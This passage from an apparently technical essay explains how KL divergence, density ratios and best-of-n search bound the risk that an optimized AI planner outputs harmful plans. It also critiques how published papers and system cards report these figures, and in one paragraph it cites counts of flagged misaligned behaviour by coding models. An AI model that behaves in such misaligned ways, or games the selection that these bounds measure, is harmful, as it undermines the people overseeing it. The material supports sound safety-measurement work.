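| SFT model | at most 1.40 nats |
| Imitator | at least 2.36 nats |
| Pretrained model | at least 3.85 nats |
| Certified safe policy | at least 8.35 nats |

The planner's probability of harm is at most 0.01% whichever row the company quotes. The SFT figure is low partly because it leaves out fine-tuning, which made useful plans 100 times as common. Some of the SFT model's advantage in the first table is real, since fine-tuning also made harmful plans a tenth as common, cutting h/u by a factor of 1,000. The company can claim that improvement if it has measured h on the SFT model.

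### Limited tests and three steps

The company doesn't know h exactly. Suppose it tests 100,000 plans from the SFT model and finds no harmful ones. The 95% upper limit on h is then 0.00003, and the limit on harm after best-of-10 rises from 0.01% to 0.03%. If h is really 0.00001, the company has only a 37% chance of finding no harmful plans in a test of that size.

The same test is weaker evidence for a reference that needs a longer search. For the imitator, 100,000 clean plans give a limit on harm of 0.3%. For the certified policy without its proof, they give no limit, because 0.00003 times a million is 30 and a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the limit at 0.1% requires about 3,000/u clean samples, which is 30,000 from the SFT model, 300,000 from the imitator and 3 billion from the certified policy. A reference that rarely produces useful plans therefore needs a proof or a far larger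 test.

Now suppose the task has three steps and the planner repeats the search at each one. The SFT row uses the tested limit on h.

| Reference | KL, at most | Harm from any single plan, at most | Largest density ratio over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 17.73 nats | 30% | 1 billion |
| SFT model | 4.21 nats | 0.09% | 1,000 |
| Imitator | 10.85 nats | 0.3% | 1 million |
| Certified safe policy | 38.45 nats | 3% | 10^18 |

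The KL limits add up over the steps. For text, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives the KL divergence of a whole sequence as the sum of the average divergences at each token, where the averages are taken over sequences from the optimized model. The limits on harm triple only if h holds in every situation the planner can reach.

The last column applies to harms that require a bad choice at all three steps. If each bad choice has a probability of one in 1,000 under the reference, best-of-10 at each step can raise the probability of making all three from one in a billion to about one in a million, and best-of-1,000 can raise it to 25%.

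The chance of success also falls with each step. The SFT planner finds a useful plan at all three steps in 28% of tasks. Restoring the original 65% success rate takes 19 draws per step instead of 10, and the limit on harm from a single plan rises from 0.09% to 0.17%.

### What a full statement contains

If the company announces only "1.40 nats", nobody else can repeat these calculations. A full statement for the three-step SFT planner, with ten draws per step, would contain the following.

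| Item | Entry for the SFT planner |
|---|---|
| Reference | The exact checkpoint and the full prompt |
| Training history | Each earlier stage, how the company chose its data and rewards, and any reset of the reference |
| Search | Best-of-10 at each of three steps, scored by the world model |
| Largest density ratio | 10 per step, 1,000 per task |
| KL divergence | At most 1.40 nats per step and 4.21 per task, averaged over the planner's outputs |
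| Evidence for h | 100,000 plans tested, none harmful; h at most 0.00003 with 95% confidence |
| Limit on harm | 0.09% per task for harm from a single plan |

The company should also describe the tested situations and how reviewers recognized harm.

The density ratio is necessary because policies with the same KL can differ widely in how often they return harmful plans. When h is 0.00001, best-of-10 returns a harmful plan at most 0.01% of the time, but another policy with the same KL of 1.40 nats could return one 16% of the time.

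The choice of direction and unit for the KL figure can even make that other policy look harmless. If the company averages over the reference's outputs instead of the policy's, the figure falls from 1.40 to 0.17 nats. If it divides the 1.40 nats by the length of a 500-token plan, the figure is below 0.003 nats per token.

The limit nh assumes that harmful plans always get the top score, and the company may want to report a less pessimistic estimate beside it. OpenAI describes a method that reuses one set of N samples to estimate the results of best-of-n. The company ranks the samples by score, with 1 for the worst and N for the best, and works out how often each would win among all possible groups of n. A sample with rank k wins in a fraction

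C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of the groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 1,000 samples and n = 10, a harmful plan at the very top wins in 1% of the groups, while one in the middle wins in about 0.002%. Adding these fractions over all harmful samples estimates the planner's probability of harm. The estimate applies only to one world model, and harmful plans that don't appear in the sample count as zero, so it can't replace the limit.

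### What published reports disclose

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 give KL figures that are hard to interpret without knowing the starting model. *ProFit* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which tokens a model learns from during fine-tuning. In later reinforcement learning, KL reached about 0.17 when training started from the base model, and stayed below 0.05 when it started from either of two fine-tuned models. *ProFit* presents the low figures as a sign that its method keeps training within a safe region. But if each run measures KL from its own starting model, as is usual, the low figures leave out the change made by fine-tuning. The runs that started from fine-tuned models could then have ended up further from the base model than the run with the higher figure.

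Units can change a figure even more. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. KL from the reference rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school maths problems, but reached only 0.003 in a run on harder problems. The paper uses these figures to check whether training is changing the model at all, so the unit hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal for a statement of pressure. If 0.084 is an average per token, the KL for a 300-token answer is about 25 nats. If it covers the whole answer, the KL is 0.084 nats. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), about a model for catalytic materials, avoids this ambiguity by printing its formula, which measures KL from the paper's own SFT model and divides by the number of tokens.

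Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, name their starting models and tasks precisely. Their language experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They found that KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its earlier abilities the model forgets, with a fit of R² = 0.71 for the language models. They average KL over the starting model's outputs, which may suit a study of forgetting because it shows what the model has stopped doing. But this average gives almost no weight to new behaviour that the starting model hardly ever showed. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes KL in both directions and separates factually supported statements from unsupported ones. A developer could similarly separate harmful from harmless outputs to show whether the change is concentrated in the harmful ones.

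One run may not be enough for a reliable figure. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots final reward against KL from the SFT policy for a range of penalty strengths. The points don't form a steadily rising curve, and the paper attributes this to considerable noise in training.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, come closest to a full statement. They start from a safe policy π0, whose risk is within the user's tolerance, and an optimized policy π. They then cap the probability of each action:

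new probability ∝ min( π(a), β · π0(a) )

The method raises β from a low value and stops before the estimated risk, including an allowance for the next unseen case, exceeds the tolerance. It estimates the risk by using density ratios to reweight the recorded outcomes of earlier policies, at first only those of the safe policy. This procedure guarantees that the average risk stays within the tolerance plus an error term, which is small if replacing one data point barely changes β. The method covers several rounds of optimization.

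The largest density ratio can exceed β, though a reader can easily confuse the two. Suppose the optimized policy takes an action 90% of the time that the safe policy takes 1% of the time. With β = 10, the cap reduces the action's probability to 10%, ten times its probability under the safe policy. The other actions also total 10%, so rescaling raises the capped action to 50%, which is 50 times its probability under the safe policy. The risk calculation accounts for the rescaling, but a statement of pressure should give the ratio after rescaling.

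Even here, measuring against the reference leaves out some selection. In one experiment modelled on protein design, the policies design sequences that must satisfy a constraint. The researchers fine-tuned the reference, a small Pythia model, on pairs of sequences in which the second improved on the first, so the model had already learned to raise the score. Without the cap, more than 80% of outputs eventually broke the constraint. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap. Such a tolerance is reasonable when a failure only wastes a test, but it would be useless for a planner that might delete backups.

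Microsoft AI (2026) gives an unusually detailed training history for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The company produced a base model by pretraining on 30 trillion tokens and midtraining in two stages, then trained three specialists from it with reinforcement learning. It combined the specialists by fine-tuning a single model on their outputs and finished with more reinforcement learning. The report includes the prompt that the maths and science training started with. At several points, the developers went back to a midtrained checkpoint and fine-tuned it on about a million successful answers from earlier reinforcement learning. A KL figure measured from one of these restarted models would leave out everything the earlier runs selected for.

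Microsoft AI also caps density ratios, but relative to the policy that generated the latest answers. Once a token is between 2.5 and 5 times as likely as under that policy, a good reward no longer pushes it higher. As with DAPO, this cap sets no fixed limit on the ratio to the original model. The company also measures something close to u. It draws 128 answers to a problem and trains on the problem only if between 10% and 80% succeed.

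System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, can contain evidence for h. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model write a new last reply to conversations typical of an earlier model's users, then labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not break its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would. If a developer used this model as a reference, best-of-10 could raise that rate to at most 0.5% and best-of-1,000 to at most 37%. OpenAI warns that user traffic changes over time and that real contexts are hard to reconstruct. The estimate is also an average across traffic, so the rate for a particular kind of request could be much higher.

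OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison shows an improvement but doesn't give the rate, which is needed for nh. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Even using Astra's pretrained model as the reference would therefore leave some selection for good behaviour uncounted.

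System cards tend to describe training only briefly. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI lists broad sources of data and says in general terms that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It uses the same wording for GPT-5.5. Anthropic covers training data and process in less than a page of the Claude Opus 5 card. A company may also have no KL figure ready to publish, because developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.
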